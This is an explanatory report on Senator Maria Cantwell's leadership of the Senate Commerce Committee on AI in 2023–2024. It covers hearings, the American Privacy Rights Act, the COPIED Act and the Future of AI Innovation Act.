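# Maria Cantwell's leadership of the Senate Commerce Committee on AI, 2023–2024

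## What could Cantwell do about AI as committee chair, and what did she say it needed?

Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, chaired the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee) from February 2021 until the 2023–2024 Congress ended. In her last two years as chair, Congress first had to decide what to do about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request. She put her name to two large bills. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) would have set national rules for personal data, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would have written the US AI Safety Institute, a testing office in the Commerce Department, into law. Congress passed neither bill, and a committee chair has much less power over a bill's final stages than over its early ones.

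### The committee and its chair

AI is not among the nineteen subjects that Senate rules assign to the Commerce Committee, but it falls under several of them: interstate commerce, communications, the regulation of consumer products and services, research and technology policy, and "standards and measurement". The committee's consumer protection subcommittee oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The law firm Akin noted in *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Maria Cantwell (D-WA) Preps Legislation* (2023) that the committee also has primary jurisdiction over the Commerce Department, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. A bill telling NIST to test AI models, or telling the FTC to punish a deceptive use of them, would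 therefore go to Cantwell's committee. Other committees handled military AI, elections and the federal workforce.

The chair calls the full committee's hearings and sets the agenda for its markups, the meetings at which members amend bills and vote on them. Cantwell had a one-seat majority, with fourteen members on the Democratic side, including the independent Kyrsten Sinema, and thirteen Republicans, led by the ranking member, Ted Cruz of Texas. If every Republican opposed a bill, losing one vote on the Democratic side would defeat it.

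After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that covers its subject. It waits there for a place on the agenda of a markup, where members often adopt a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text. If a majority approves, the committee orders the bill reported. The chair then files it with the Senate, and it goes on the legislative calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor. The majority leader has most of the say over what happens next. Uncontroversial bills usually pass by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. A contested bill needs floor time and, in practice, sixty votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. A bill that has not finished this process when the two-year Congress ends must start again.

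One of the committee's AI bills took more than 13 months to go from referral to report, according to LegiList, a bill-tracking site. The Senate referred the bill to the committee on October 30, 2023. The committee voted for it on July 31, 2024, and Cantwell reported it to the full Senate on December 17, a little over two weeks before that Congress expired.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025), the committee received 501 bills in 2023 and 2024 and reported or released 60. Seven of those 60 became law on their own. Separately, 60 of the 501 became law wholly or partly inside other legislation, so a sponsor's best hope was usually to get a bill included in a larger one that Congress felt obliged to pass.

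### An earlier AI law

Cantwell had already got one AI measure through this way. In December 2017 she, the Republican Todd Young of Indiana and the Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, with companion sponsors from both parties in the House. The United States had no federal policy on AI, according to *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), from Senator Cantwell's office. The bill put the Commerce Department in charge of AI policy and required it to assemble a committee of outside advisers, who would have eighteen months to make recommendations on changes to the workforce, individual privacy, the competitiveness of American companies, and unbiased AI.

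The sponsors tried again in 2020 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development And Understanding*, 2020). This time the proposal went into the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill and which created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The Commerce Department appointed the committee's members in April 2022, and they delivered their first report a year later. The law was modest because the advisers could only make recommendations. But its four questions are close to the ones Cantwell was still asking in 2023, and Young was again her Republican partner on the Future of AI Innovation Act.

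### Schumer's forums and a new institute

Other senators also led work on AI. Chuck Schumer of New York, the majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Young. It held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 and nine "AI Insight Forums" that fall, on topics including the workforce, elections, privacy and national security. More than 150 experts took part. In its May 2024 roadmap, the group urged Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI innovation. It also asked for money for the AI Safety Institute and for prize competitions like those in Cantwell's bill.

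The roadmap was advice, and Schumer left it to the committees to turn it into law. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, and he named the Commerce Committee as the one looking at AI innovation. He hoped to pass legislation by the end of the year, an election year with about seven months left.

The executive branch had moved faster. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and his administration announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute, led by NIST, would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide places for researchers to evaluate emerging risks (Department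 of Commerce, 2023). NIST (2023) called for outside participants to join a consortium to work on evaluation methods. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal year 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute, and a later president could undo what Biden had ordered. On the day of the order, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Applauds President Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, Cantwell welcomed an institute that would set standards for third-party testing and added that Congress must legislate "a permanent framework" for developing and deploying AI.

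### Three hearings

Three of the committee's hearings in 2023 and 2024 had AI in their titles. Cantwell convened one of them.

| Date | Title | Level | Convened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2023 | The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence | Consumer protection subcommittee | John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado) |
| July 11, 2024 | The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant | Full committee | Maria Cantwell |
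| November 19, 2024 | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | Consumer protection subcommittee | John Hickenlooper |

Two other hearings came close to the subject. The consumer protection subcommittee held one on data security on May 8, 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hearings* page shows Cruz hosting a field hearing in Dallas on June 26 about "revenge porn", the subject of a bill that also covered AI-made intimate images. The official records don't reliably distinguish full committee hearings from subcommittee hearings. The activities report lists subcommittee hearings under a heading for the full committee, and the Senate Commerce Committee's web notice for November 19, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024), is labeled "Full Committee Hearing" although its text announces a subcommittee hearing.

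Three hearings is a small number for this committee, which held 51 in the two years. Of those, 11 were on nominations and 12 of the rest were on aviation. Aviation also shows what a chair could achieve with her ranking member's support. Cantwell and Cruz jointly backed a substitute for the bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration, the committee adopted it with 83 bipartisan amendments in February 2024, and Biden signed a compromise version in May.

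#### September 2023: who should check the companies?

Hickenlooper's first AI hearing had four witnesses: Victoria Espinel of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies; Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University and a NAIAC member; Sam Gregory, director of the organization WITNESS; and Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association. Espinel and Krishnan both wanted Congress to pass binding rules, but they disagreed about who should verify that a company had followed them.

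Hendrix (2023) published their testimony in *Transcript*. Espinel asked for a law on high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that decide whether a person gets a job or home healthcare. Companies would have to run risk-management programs, assess the impact of their systems and publicly certify that they had done so. She argued that the law should also set separate duties for companies that build AI and companies that use it, since each knows and can fix different things about a system.

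Krishnan wanted someone outside the company to check its AI. Developers would document their training data in a standard form, including its sources and their right to use it, and a trusted third party could verify the document as an auditor verifies a financial statement. For uses such as healthcare, hiring and criminal justice, NIST would write standards and the law would require a validation report on each system. He also wanted mandatory watermarks on AI-generated content and a tool to detect them. Espinel's plan would be cheaper and quicker to put in place, but it relies on the company's word about its own product, and Krishnan complained that leading vendors would not disclose how they had trained their models.

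Both plans went further than the bill Cantwell introduced seven months later, which relied on voluntary standards.

Cantwell's remarks, printed in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were mostly about fraud. She described a scammer who used AI to imitate a daughter's voice in a call to her family in Pierce County, Washington. The voice said she had been in a car accident and that a man was threatening to hurt her unless they wired $10,000. Cantwell also mentioned a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon that had made the stock market dip. She promised a bill on deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate real people or events), praised detection research by the Pentagon's agency DARPA, and told the subcommittee that AI rules and privacy protections "go hand in hand".

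#### November 2024: fraud

By the second subcommittee hearing, Republicans had won the Senate and Cantwell had weeks left as chair. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), does not list her among the senators present, but she sent written questions to three of the four witnesses: Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies faked images; Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports; and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic. The fourth witness was Dorota Mani, whose daughter had been depicted in deepfake pornography.

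Hickenlooper described scammers who clone a relative's voice and beg for ransom. He showed a map of differing state laws on deepfakes and called for a consistent federal approach. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, cited FTC data showing $10 billion in scam losses, up $1 billion in a year. She blamed AI for much of the rise, but the total covers all scams and she didn't estimate AI's share. *Senate Commerce Committee ponders accountability for AI-assisted scams*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, described the hearing as a preview of how lawmakers might assign liability when criminals use AI.

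The hearing was also a last push for legislation. According to Mintz's *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams* (2024), Hickenlooper vowed to get five bipartisan AI bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, passed before the Congress ended.

### What Cantwell asked for

Outside hearings, Cantwell's most developed theme was work. On August 21, 2023 (the date given by the trade news site MeriTalk), she hosted a "Future of AI" forum in Seattle with the director of NIST, executives from Microsoft and Amazon, university researchers and a labor leader. Her model was the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education. "We need an AI education bill," she told the audience, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Calls for AI Bill to Prepare Workers for Jobs*, and she wanted at least one million people retrained, particularly through apprenticeships, so that they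 could earn while they learned. The bills that followed were much smaller. One supported AI education through the National Science Foundation, and another had the Commerce Department prepare training materials for small businesses. When the committee approved them on July 31, 2024, she pointed to Seattle's fast growth in AI jobs in a release distributed by Public (2024).

At the Seattle forum, Cantwell also described the benefits she saw in AI. Exhibitors from the region brought a machine that kills weeds with lasers, a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that was helping with the response to the Maui fires, and software that finds illegal fishing in satellite images. Cantwell talked about farmers using AI to know how much water each acre needs. She said that AI might help with climate change, hunger and disease, and that Americans should not shy away from it.

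Deepfakes were the danger Cantwell raised most often. The day after the Pierce County story, her office published *Cantwell Calls for More Resources to Support Journalists Reckoning with Deepfakes*, in which she called local journalism "the ecosystem that keeps the trust". The promised bill, the COPIED Act, took ten months. She introduced it with Blackburn and Heinrich on July 11, 2024 (National Newspaper Association, *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich introduce legislation to combat AI deepfakes*, 2024). The committee had still not considered it in November.

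On foreign policy, Cantwell talked more about allies than rivals. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says Federal Privacy Legislation Key to Addressing AI Scams*, from September 2023, she suggested working with like-minded countries against deepfakes, and that October she praised the AI principles and company code of conduct that the G7 governments had adopted. Her April 2024 bill proposed a coalition with allies on technical standards. The committee's release announcing it, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, warned of investment by "foreign adversaries and competitors" without naming China. Blackburn had named China at the September 2023 hearing and argued that the United States could not give it any advantage.

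Cantwell and her colleagues repeatedly raised concerns about fraud, job losses, privacy and discrimination. Catastrophic risks came up less often, and from other people. Blackburn complained in 2023 that many discussions of AI had focused on "doomsday scenarios"; she thought it important to prevent catastrophic events but did not want senators to lose sight of the benefits. Schumer's group listed doomsday scenarios among the potential risks that led it to form, and devoted one of its nine forums to safeguarding against AI risks. Farid told the fraud hearing that chatbots had given instructions for making dangerous weapons.

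Cantwell did not mention the misuse of AI to cause mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI in her opening statement of September 2023, her response to Biden's order, or her comments on introducing the Future of AI Innovation Act. She came closest to doing so after Schumer's first forum, on September 13, 2023. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Reacts to Senate Artificial Intelligence Forum*, she listed labor disruption and bias as the risks under discussion, then endorsed Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's view that AI works better with "copilots" than on autopilot.

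## Why did Cantwell tie AI to privacy law, and what became of the privacy bill?

The United States has no general law on what companies may do with personal data. Cantwell had wanted one for years, and she argued that AI made it urgent because it gave companies new reasons to collect data and new ways to misuse it. She made the case at a full committee hearing on July 11, 2024. Two weeks earlier, a House committee had called off its vote on the privacy bill she had helped write, and the bill never advanced.

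### The argument

Cantwell opened with abuses that were already happening, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). A Seattle man's car insurance rose 21 percent because his car was recording how he drove, and the data reached his insurer through data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Brokers were selling contact details and health information about military personnel for as little as 12 cents, and researchers at Duke University had bought such data on thousands of them. A nonprofit suicide crisis line had given for-profit affiliates data from its conversations, which they used to train an AI product.

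Only the crisis line's case involved training an AI. The others needed only a sensor, a broker and a buyer. Cantwell acknowledged this, calling these abuses "bad enough" and AI an "accelerant". Her argument that AI would accelerate them had three steps, and she took much of it from her first witness, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington.

First, AI raises the demand for personal data. Calo explained in his *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024) that developers have an incentive to copy whatever they can find online, and to gather as much data as possible from their own customers and keep it indefinitely. Cantwell added a forecast that companies could run out of new, high-quality public data for training language models as early as 2026. After that, she said, nothing would stop them from using private data.

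Her wording fits a June 2024 forecast by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Cantwell gave the early end of that range, which has six years left as of December 2026. Developers are still releasing stronger models, but this does not show whether public text is running out, because they can also train on AI-generated text, licensed material and their users' data. Companies had not waited for a shortage to turn to user data. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the hearing that Meta and Google had recently changed their terms to allow training on it. Meta had notified its European users but not its American ones.

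The second step is inference. Many privacy laws protect sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, more strictly than ordinary ones, such as a shopping list. Calo argued that AI breaks down this distinction by inferring sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Target had reportedly identified pregnant customers from changes in their shopping, and researchers had predicted postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy. These examples date from 2012 and 2013, so the problem is older than generative AI. Kak cited newer research suggesting that chatbots can infer personal details even from prompts that seem anonymous.

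Third, AI makes it easier for companies and criminals to act on what they know about people. Calo warned of a market in which companies charge each customer the most that person will pay at that moment. He said Uber had once studied whether people would accept higher fares when their phone batteries were low. In a written question after the hearing, Cantwell cited research by Mozilla and Consumers International, which found that the dating app Tinder charged American users between $4.99 and $26.99 for the same service and that older people tended to pay more.

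Cantwell also used fraud and propaganda to argue for a privacy law, though the case for one is weakest there. She returned to the voice-cloning scams she had raised in 2023 and added a Russian network of fake accounts that the Justice Department had just dismantled. Calo agreed about the danger but pointed out that Russian propagandists would not obey an American law. When Cantwell asked him in writing how a privacy law could prevent deepfake scams, he answered that it could help keep consumer data from being used for them. That might deprive some scams of personal details, but it would do little to stop a criminal who copies a voice from a public video.

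The other two witnesses also wanted a national law. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that without one, companies would compete by exploiting personal data. Morgan Reed of ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software firms, called AI one of the most important reasons for Congress to act, but did not want Cantwell's bill.

### From the 2022 bill to the 2024 draft

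In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved an earlier privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2. Cantwell refused to back it, publicly citing weak enforcement. An early draft would have made people wait four years before they could sue a company, and the version the committee approved still made them wait two. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, also objected, saying the bill would override stronger protections in California. It never reached the House floor.

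On April 7, 2024, Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who now chaired the House committee, released a draft of APRA. They called it "the best opportunity we've had in decades" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*. The draft combined parts of the 2022 bill with language from an earlier privacy bill by Cantwell, according to IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act*. It would replace state laws with a federal one (preemption), as Republicans had long wanted, and let individuals sue (a private right of action), as Democrats had wanted. People would no longer have to wait years before suing. The Congressional Research Service (2024) identified that immediate right to sue and a right to opt out of certain algorithms as notable features.

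The bill's central rule was data minimization. The draft text, *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), would have let a company collect, use, keep or pass on personal data only as far as necessary to provide something the person had asked for, to send communications the person would reasonably expect, or to serve one of fifteen listed purposes, such as security or product recalls. The company would have had to follow this rule whatever the customer had agreed to.

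Training an AI model was not on the list, so a company could not simply have decided to train on its customers' messages. But it could have removed identifying details from data it already held lawfully and used the result to develop or improve a product. The draft also did not cover most publicly available information, including much of what AI developers copy from the web. It would therefore have restricted the use of private data, which Cantwell feared companies would turn to next, more than the scraping that Calo described.

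The draft was stronger on inference. If a company processed data to identify a sensitive fact about a person, that data would also have counted as sensitive, and the company would have needed the person's express consent to pass it to a third party. This partly met Calo's request that Congress treat inferring such facts like collecting them.

The draft would have preempted state laws "covered by" the act, except for sixteen categories that included civil rights, employee privacy and health privacy laws. Individuals could have sued to recover their actual losses and legal costs, usually after giving the company 30 days' notice. But only the FTC and state officials could have enforced the central data minimization rule.

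### How the algorithm rules would have worked

APRA would also have regulated AI through its rules for any "covered algorithm", a computational process that uses personal data to make a decision or help a human make one. A hiring tool illustrates how the rules would have worked and their limits.

Under the draft, a retailer with revenue above $250 million a year and data on tens of millions of customers would have been a "large data holder" with extra duties. If it used software to score job applicants and its recruiters interviewed only those with the highest scores, the algorithm rules could have applied even though a recruiter made the final choice. They would not have applied if the software scored only résumés and application forms, because the draft did not cover information that an employer collects in a job application and uses solely for that purpose.

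Suppose the retailer invites applicants to link their customer accounts, and the software scores their purchase histories as well. Without the invitation, data minimization would probably have forbidden this. The retailer keeps those records for other purposes, so they are covered data, and four sets of rules apply.

- **Design evaluation.** Before using the software, whoever developed it would have to examine its design, inputs and training data to reduce the risk of certain harms. Those included harms involving access to jobs and "disparate impact", a worse outcome for one group than for another even if nobody intended it. If the retailer bought the software, this duty would fall on the vendor.
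- **Impact assessment.** Every year the retailer would have to describe the software's purpose, data and outputs, explain why it was necessary, and set out what it was doing to prevent harm. The assessment would go to the FTC within 30 days. The retailer could publish a summary but would not have to.
- **Notice and opt-out.** Each applicant would have to receive a clear explanation of how the software affected the decision, and a chance to refuse it. The April draft did not specify what would happen to an applicant who refused. A later version did: a human would make the decision, according to the R Street Institute's *Analyzing the Latest Changes to the American Privacy Rights Act*.
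- **Civil rights protection.** The retailer could not use personal data in a way that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. But the draft applied this ban to "the equal enjoyment of goods or services", and a job is not obviously either. A rejected applicant might have had to rely on existing employment law.

An applicant who never received the notice could sue, but would have to prove how its absence had harmed them. If the retailer skipped its annual assessment, the applicant could only complain to the FTC or the state.

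Much would therefore have depended on how honestly companies assessed themselves. Kak supported impact assessments but warned that they could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" unless independent evaluators did them and companies faced consequences for leaving harms unfixed. The House's May revision moved a little toward independent evaluation. According to the *American Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet*, a large company using AI for a consequential decision could choose between an independent audit and an annual self-assessment submitted to a different agency in the Commerce Department.

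### How the bill fell apart

McMorris Rodgers took the draft to her House committee first. A subcommittee approved it in May, and the full committee scheduled its markup for June 27. About a week before the markup, the committee published a new text without the civil rights and algorithm sections, apparently to win over House Republicans. McMorris Rodgers introduced the shortened bill as H.R. 8818 on June 25.

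The concession turned civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, against the bill. House Republican leaders still opposed it, and McMorris Rodgers called off the markup shortly before it was due to begin. She had already announced that she would leave Congress at the end of the year, so the bill was also about to lose its main Republican sponsor.

Nobody introduced a Senate version of APRA, so it was not on the agenda when the Commerce Committee voted on a group of AI bills at the end of July. Cantwell could have introduced it herself, but with Cruz against it she had little chance of finding the votes.

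Cantwell also did not respond to the cuts at the July 11 hearing. She told the committee that the legislation she and McMorris Rodgers had worked on would protect people's private data, but did not say which version she meant. The others spoke as if the bill had not changed. In written testimony, Kak attributed the opt-out right to the "latest text" of APRA and cited the April announcement. Cruz attacked the algorithm rules as part of the current bill, two weeks after the House had introduced a version without them.

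### The objections

Cruz said he supported a national privacy standard as long as Congress set it, not the FTC. He argued that APRA gave far too much power to the agency's "unelected commissioners". The April draft did give the FTC a new bureau and the power to add to the list of sensitive data. But it would also have ended the broad privacy rules the FTC was already drafting on its own authority, which was a real concession to anyone worried about the agency's reach.

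His second objection was that the algorithm rules regulated content "under the guise of civil rights" and would help what he called the Biden White House's "DEI speech police". He had some basis for this, because the bill's definition of a covered algorithm included software that ranks, recommends or amplifies information. A social media company could have had to assess its news feed for unequal effects and send the results to federal officials. But neither section let the FTC order posts removed, and companies would also have had to assess effects on people registered with different political parties. Conservatives who suspected the platforms of bias might have found those assessments useful.

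Cruz preferred to give people control of their data and enough information to make their own choices. When another Republican raised the same idea, Tiwari and Kak both replied that consent had not worked. Tiwari said no ordinary consumer could understand everything that might happen to their data, so the law had to forbid some practices even when customers agreed to them. This disagreement is more fundamental than the one about the FTC, because data minimization makes sense only if Tiwari is right.

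Reed opposed data minimization on different grounds. AI is often useful, he wrote, because it finds things nobody was looking for, so a firm may not know all its purposes when it collects the data. He wanted Congress to prohibit specific harmful uses and allow the rest. Kak thought this flexibility was the danger, because companies were using AI as a "catch-all justification" to combine data and store it forever. The FTC had already penalized Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings with a similar justification.

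But Reed's main complaint was that APRA exempted small businesses. The draft defined these as firms with average annual revenue of at most $40 million that handled the data of at most 200,000 people, apart from payment data, and did not sell any of it. Reed called the exemption a "nonstarter" because a firm outside the federal law might also fall outside its preemption clause. Small firms would then have to follow 19 different state laws while their large competitors followed one, so a firm might even start selling data to lose its exemption.

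He said this more firmly aloud than in writing, where he claimed only that the exemption "could potentially" deny small firms the benefit. The draft was unclear on this point. Reed also acknowledged that many states exempt small businesses, although each defines them differently. Kak answered that bills such as APRA already adjusted their requirements to a company's size, and that limits on data collection would help small firms by weakening the largest companies' advantage. Calo also favored lighter duties for small firms. Neither addressed the preemption problem. Congress could have fixed it by applying preemption to exempt firms or, as Reed preferred, by covering those firms and giving them a simpler way to comply.

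Cantwell was firm about preemption. Calo told Senator Roger Wicker that in a perfect world states could add protections to a federal minimum, but it was very difficult to run global systems differently in each state. Cantwell summed this up as "you have to have a Federal preemption", which was more definite than his answer.

The civil rights groups objected to the opposite change, the deletion of sections that would have required companies to check for discrimination beforehand and tell people when software was involved. They preferred no bill to the shortened one because they thought a privacy law that let companies use personal data to discriminate would fail the people with the most to lose. Existing civil rights law did not replace the deleted duties. Discrimination is already illegal whatever tool a company uses, which is the usual reply to the groups' objection. Senator Eric Schmitt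 made a similar point about fraud at the hearing, and Kak acknowledged in testimony that federal agencies were applying existing laws to algorithms in housing and employment. But those laws mostly work after the harm, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

### The COPIED Act

The COPIED Act, which Cantwell and Blackburn announced on the day of the hearing, was narrower than APRA and covered creative work as well as deepfakes. It directed NIST to develop standards for watermarks and for provenance information, a machine-readable record of where content came from and whether AI had made or altered it. Companies offering AI tools would have to let users attach such a record, and nobody could remove it to deceive others. Developers would need the owner's consent to train AI on work that carried a provenance record. The FTC, state attorneys general and owners could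 sue violators.

Cantwell said the COPIED Act would put local journalists, artists and musicians "back in control of their content". Journalism was also part of her interest in privacy. She told the hearing that what first "got me going" on a privacy law was the shift of advertising money to the internet, which by then took about two-thirds of all ad spending. Personal data had helped draw that money away from newspapers and broadcasters, and now AI companies wanted their articles as well. The COPIED Act also failed to pass before the Congress ended.

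## What would the Future of AI Innovation Act have done?

S. 4178 would have made the AI Safety Institute a permanent part of NIST, opened testbeds at the national laboratories to AI developers, and started programs on international standards, public data and prizes. Participation would have been voluntary for companies, and the bill put no new duties on them, unlike APRA, Cantwell's other large bill.

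Cantwell introduced the bill on April 18, 2024. She and Young then wrote a substitute, which the committee amended and approved on July 31. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), as she reported it to the Senate that December, contains both texts, with the April text struck out. The substitute protected companies' secrets more strongly than the April bill did and gave the Institute less to do on safety.

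### What a law would have changed

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Cantwell described the bill as codifying an Institute that was "already developing voluntary guidelines and tests".

The act would mainly have made the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute harder for a later administration to undo. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The substitute version of the bill would have written the original name into statute, so changing it officially would have required another act of Congress.

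The bill would also have exempted companies' confidential material from public records requests and raised NIST's quota of specially hired experts, both of which require legislation. But it couldn't have guaranteed that the office worked well, because Congress could still have underfunded it and an unsympathetic administration could have left it understaffed.

### The Institute's duties

Section 101 of the substitute gave "the Director", presumably the director of NIST, 90 days to establish the Institute, down from a year in the April text. The Institute's mission would have been to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. In April the sponsors had also wanted it to help agencies adopt AI and to promote innovation by companies of all sizes.

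The Institute would have assessed AI systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered. It would have supported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and set up blue teams, which look for security holes on an owner's behalf and suggest repairs. It would have published tools to help developers protect their models, including against "data poisoning", where an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. The Act would also have required it to develop methods for detecting synthetic content, labeling it and tracing its origin, which reflects Cantwell's concern about deepfakes.

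The Institute would also have worked with its counterparts abroad, cataloged the tests that industry and academia already used, and evaluated the quality of those tests. Evaluating the tests may have been the most useful of these tasks, because a company can pass a flawed test without cheating.

The April text had asked for more, as the comparison below shows.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Substitute as amended |
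|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A director reporting to the head of NIST | No such post |
| Research | Measurement research on model safety, capabilities, interpretability, privacy and other subjects | Not listed |
| Evaluations | Regular benchmarking and capability evaluations, with red-teaming where appropriate | Assessing systems and supporting red-teaming |
| Incidents | Guidelines to help agencies track harm caused by AI; sharing incident data with allies | Not listed |
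| Rights and transparency | Voluntary guidelines on privacy and other rights, and on documenting datasets and models | Not listed |
| Company secrets | No duty to disclose them | No duty to disclose them, an exemption from public records requests, and limits on who may see them |
| Entities controlled by certain foreign governments | No rule | No access to the Institute's resources |

The wording changed in the same direction. The April version would have had the Institute develop practices for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI. The substitute replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure", and its section 101 uses "safety" only in the Institute's name.

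These deletions mattered less than they appear to in the table. The substitute introduced its list of functions with the word "include", so the Institute could have done other things as well, and measurement research is NIST's ordinary work. A leader could still have supported research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, but could also have dropped it without breaking the law, whereas the April text made it a duty. The R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government*, from a free-market think tank, had counted the research program among the bill's welcome developments.

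The missing director may have been a drafting mistake. A later section of the substitute still mentions a "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", although nothing in the text creates the position. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned that the lack of a director could hinder decisions in the AI Safety Institute's first year.

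The substitute would also have required NIST to set up, within 180 days, a consortium of universities, laboratories, companies and civil society groups like the one it had already begun to assemble. NIST would have had to consult the consortium at least every quarter and report to Congress each year on its members' contributions.

The substitute added confidentiality rules that were generous to companies. Public records law already protects trade secrets, but the agency holding a document normally decides whether the protection applies. Under the bill, anything a company deemed confidential would have been exempt from disclosure, and only the company and the Institute could have seen it. The Institute could still have released "aggregated, deidentified information" to the public and other agencies.

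The committee added the bar on foreign-controlled entities later still, before approving the bill. The text Cantwell and Young first offered, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), does not include it. The bar covered any entity under the ownership, control or influence of the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The definition of influence depended on a threat to classified information or to contracts involving it, which would have been awkward to apply to a company that handled neither.

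Finally, both versions stated that the section gave the director of NIST no new enforcement authority. Since NIST does not regulate companies, the Institute could have advised developers but not given them orders.

### Testbeds and model tests

Section 102 of the substitute would have required NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testbed program within a year. The bill defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. The program would have drawn on the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets that few companies could match. It would have ended after seven years.

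The testbeds' priorities would have included threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and autonomous offensive cyber capabilities, meaning an AI system's ability to attack computers by itself. The laboratories could have used classified testbeds where necessary. The agencies would also have had to consider how their tests applied to models trained mainly on biological data that could help create "a pandemic or biological weapon", a phrase the April text did not contain. Cantwell had not talked about mass-casualty weapons when she introduced the bill.

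A change in wording could have caused trouble. Under the April text, the agencies would have looked for scenarios in which someone could deploy an AI system in a way that posed security risks. The substitute changed their task to identifying "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems". A model that explains how to make a nerve agent may have no security vulnerability in the usual sense, since it is doing what the user asked. The list of weapons makes it fairly clear that the sponsors meant to cover such a model, but the April wording fitted that intention better.

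The same section would have created a voluntary test program for foundation models, which are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Companies selling AI agents or robots built on such models could also have taken part. The sponsors' April version listed seven tasks for the program, including measuring accuracy and bias, looking for unexpected behavior and, where officials thought it appropriate, publishing the findings for a general audience. It put the Institute's director in charge. The substitute replaced the list with one sentence offering companies "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models, and put the heads of NIST and the Energy Department in charge of the program.

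### Allies, barriers, data, prizes and experts

The rest of the bill was mostly about competitiveness. In the Senate Commerce Committee's April announcement, Young spoke of a "fertile environment for AI innovation", and Blackburn said the government should help technological advancement rather than hinder it.

NIST would have sought alliances with like-minded governments to support private-sector standards and get American ones adopted internationally. The committee added a condition that China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that it had kept the commitments it made on entering the World Trade Organization. Officials would then have had to give Congress a report justifying cooperation on national security grounds and explaining how they would address human rights concerns. The Future of Life Institute objected that this could impede technical cooperation on safety with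 a major AI power. The condition applied only to membership in the alliances, however, and did not forbid separate talks between the two governments.

**Regulatory barriers.** The bill would have given the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, a year to report on federal laws and rules that impede AI innovation. It did not require a report on gaps in the rules, though the Future of Life Institute thought the study should cover those gaps too.

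**Public data.** The White House science office would have picked 20 government datasets to improve or create for training and testing AI, choosing ones that private companies were unlikely to pay for. The April text required agencies to fund this work if Congress gave them the money, while the substitute let them choose whether to start it.

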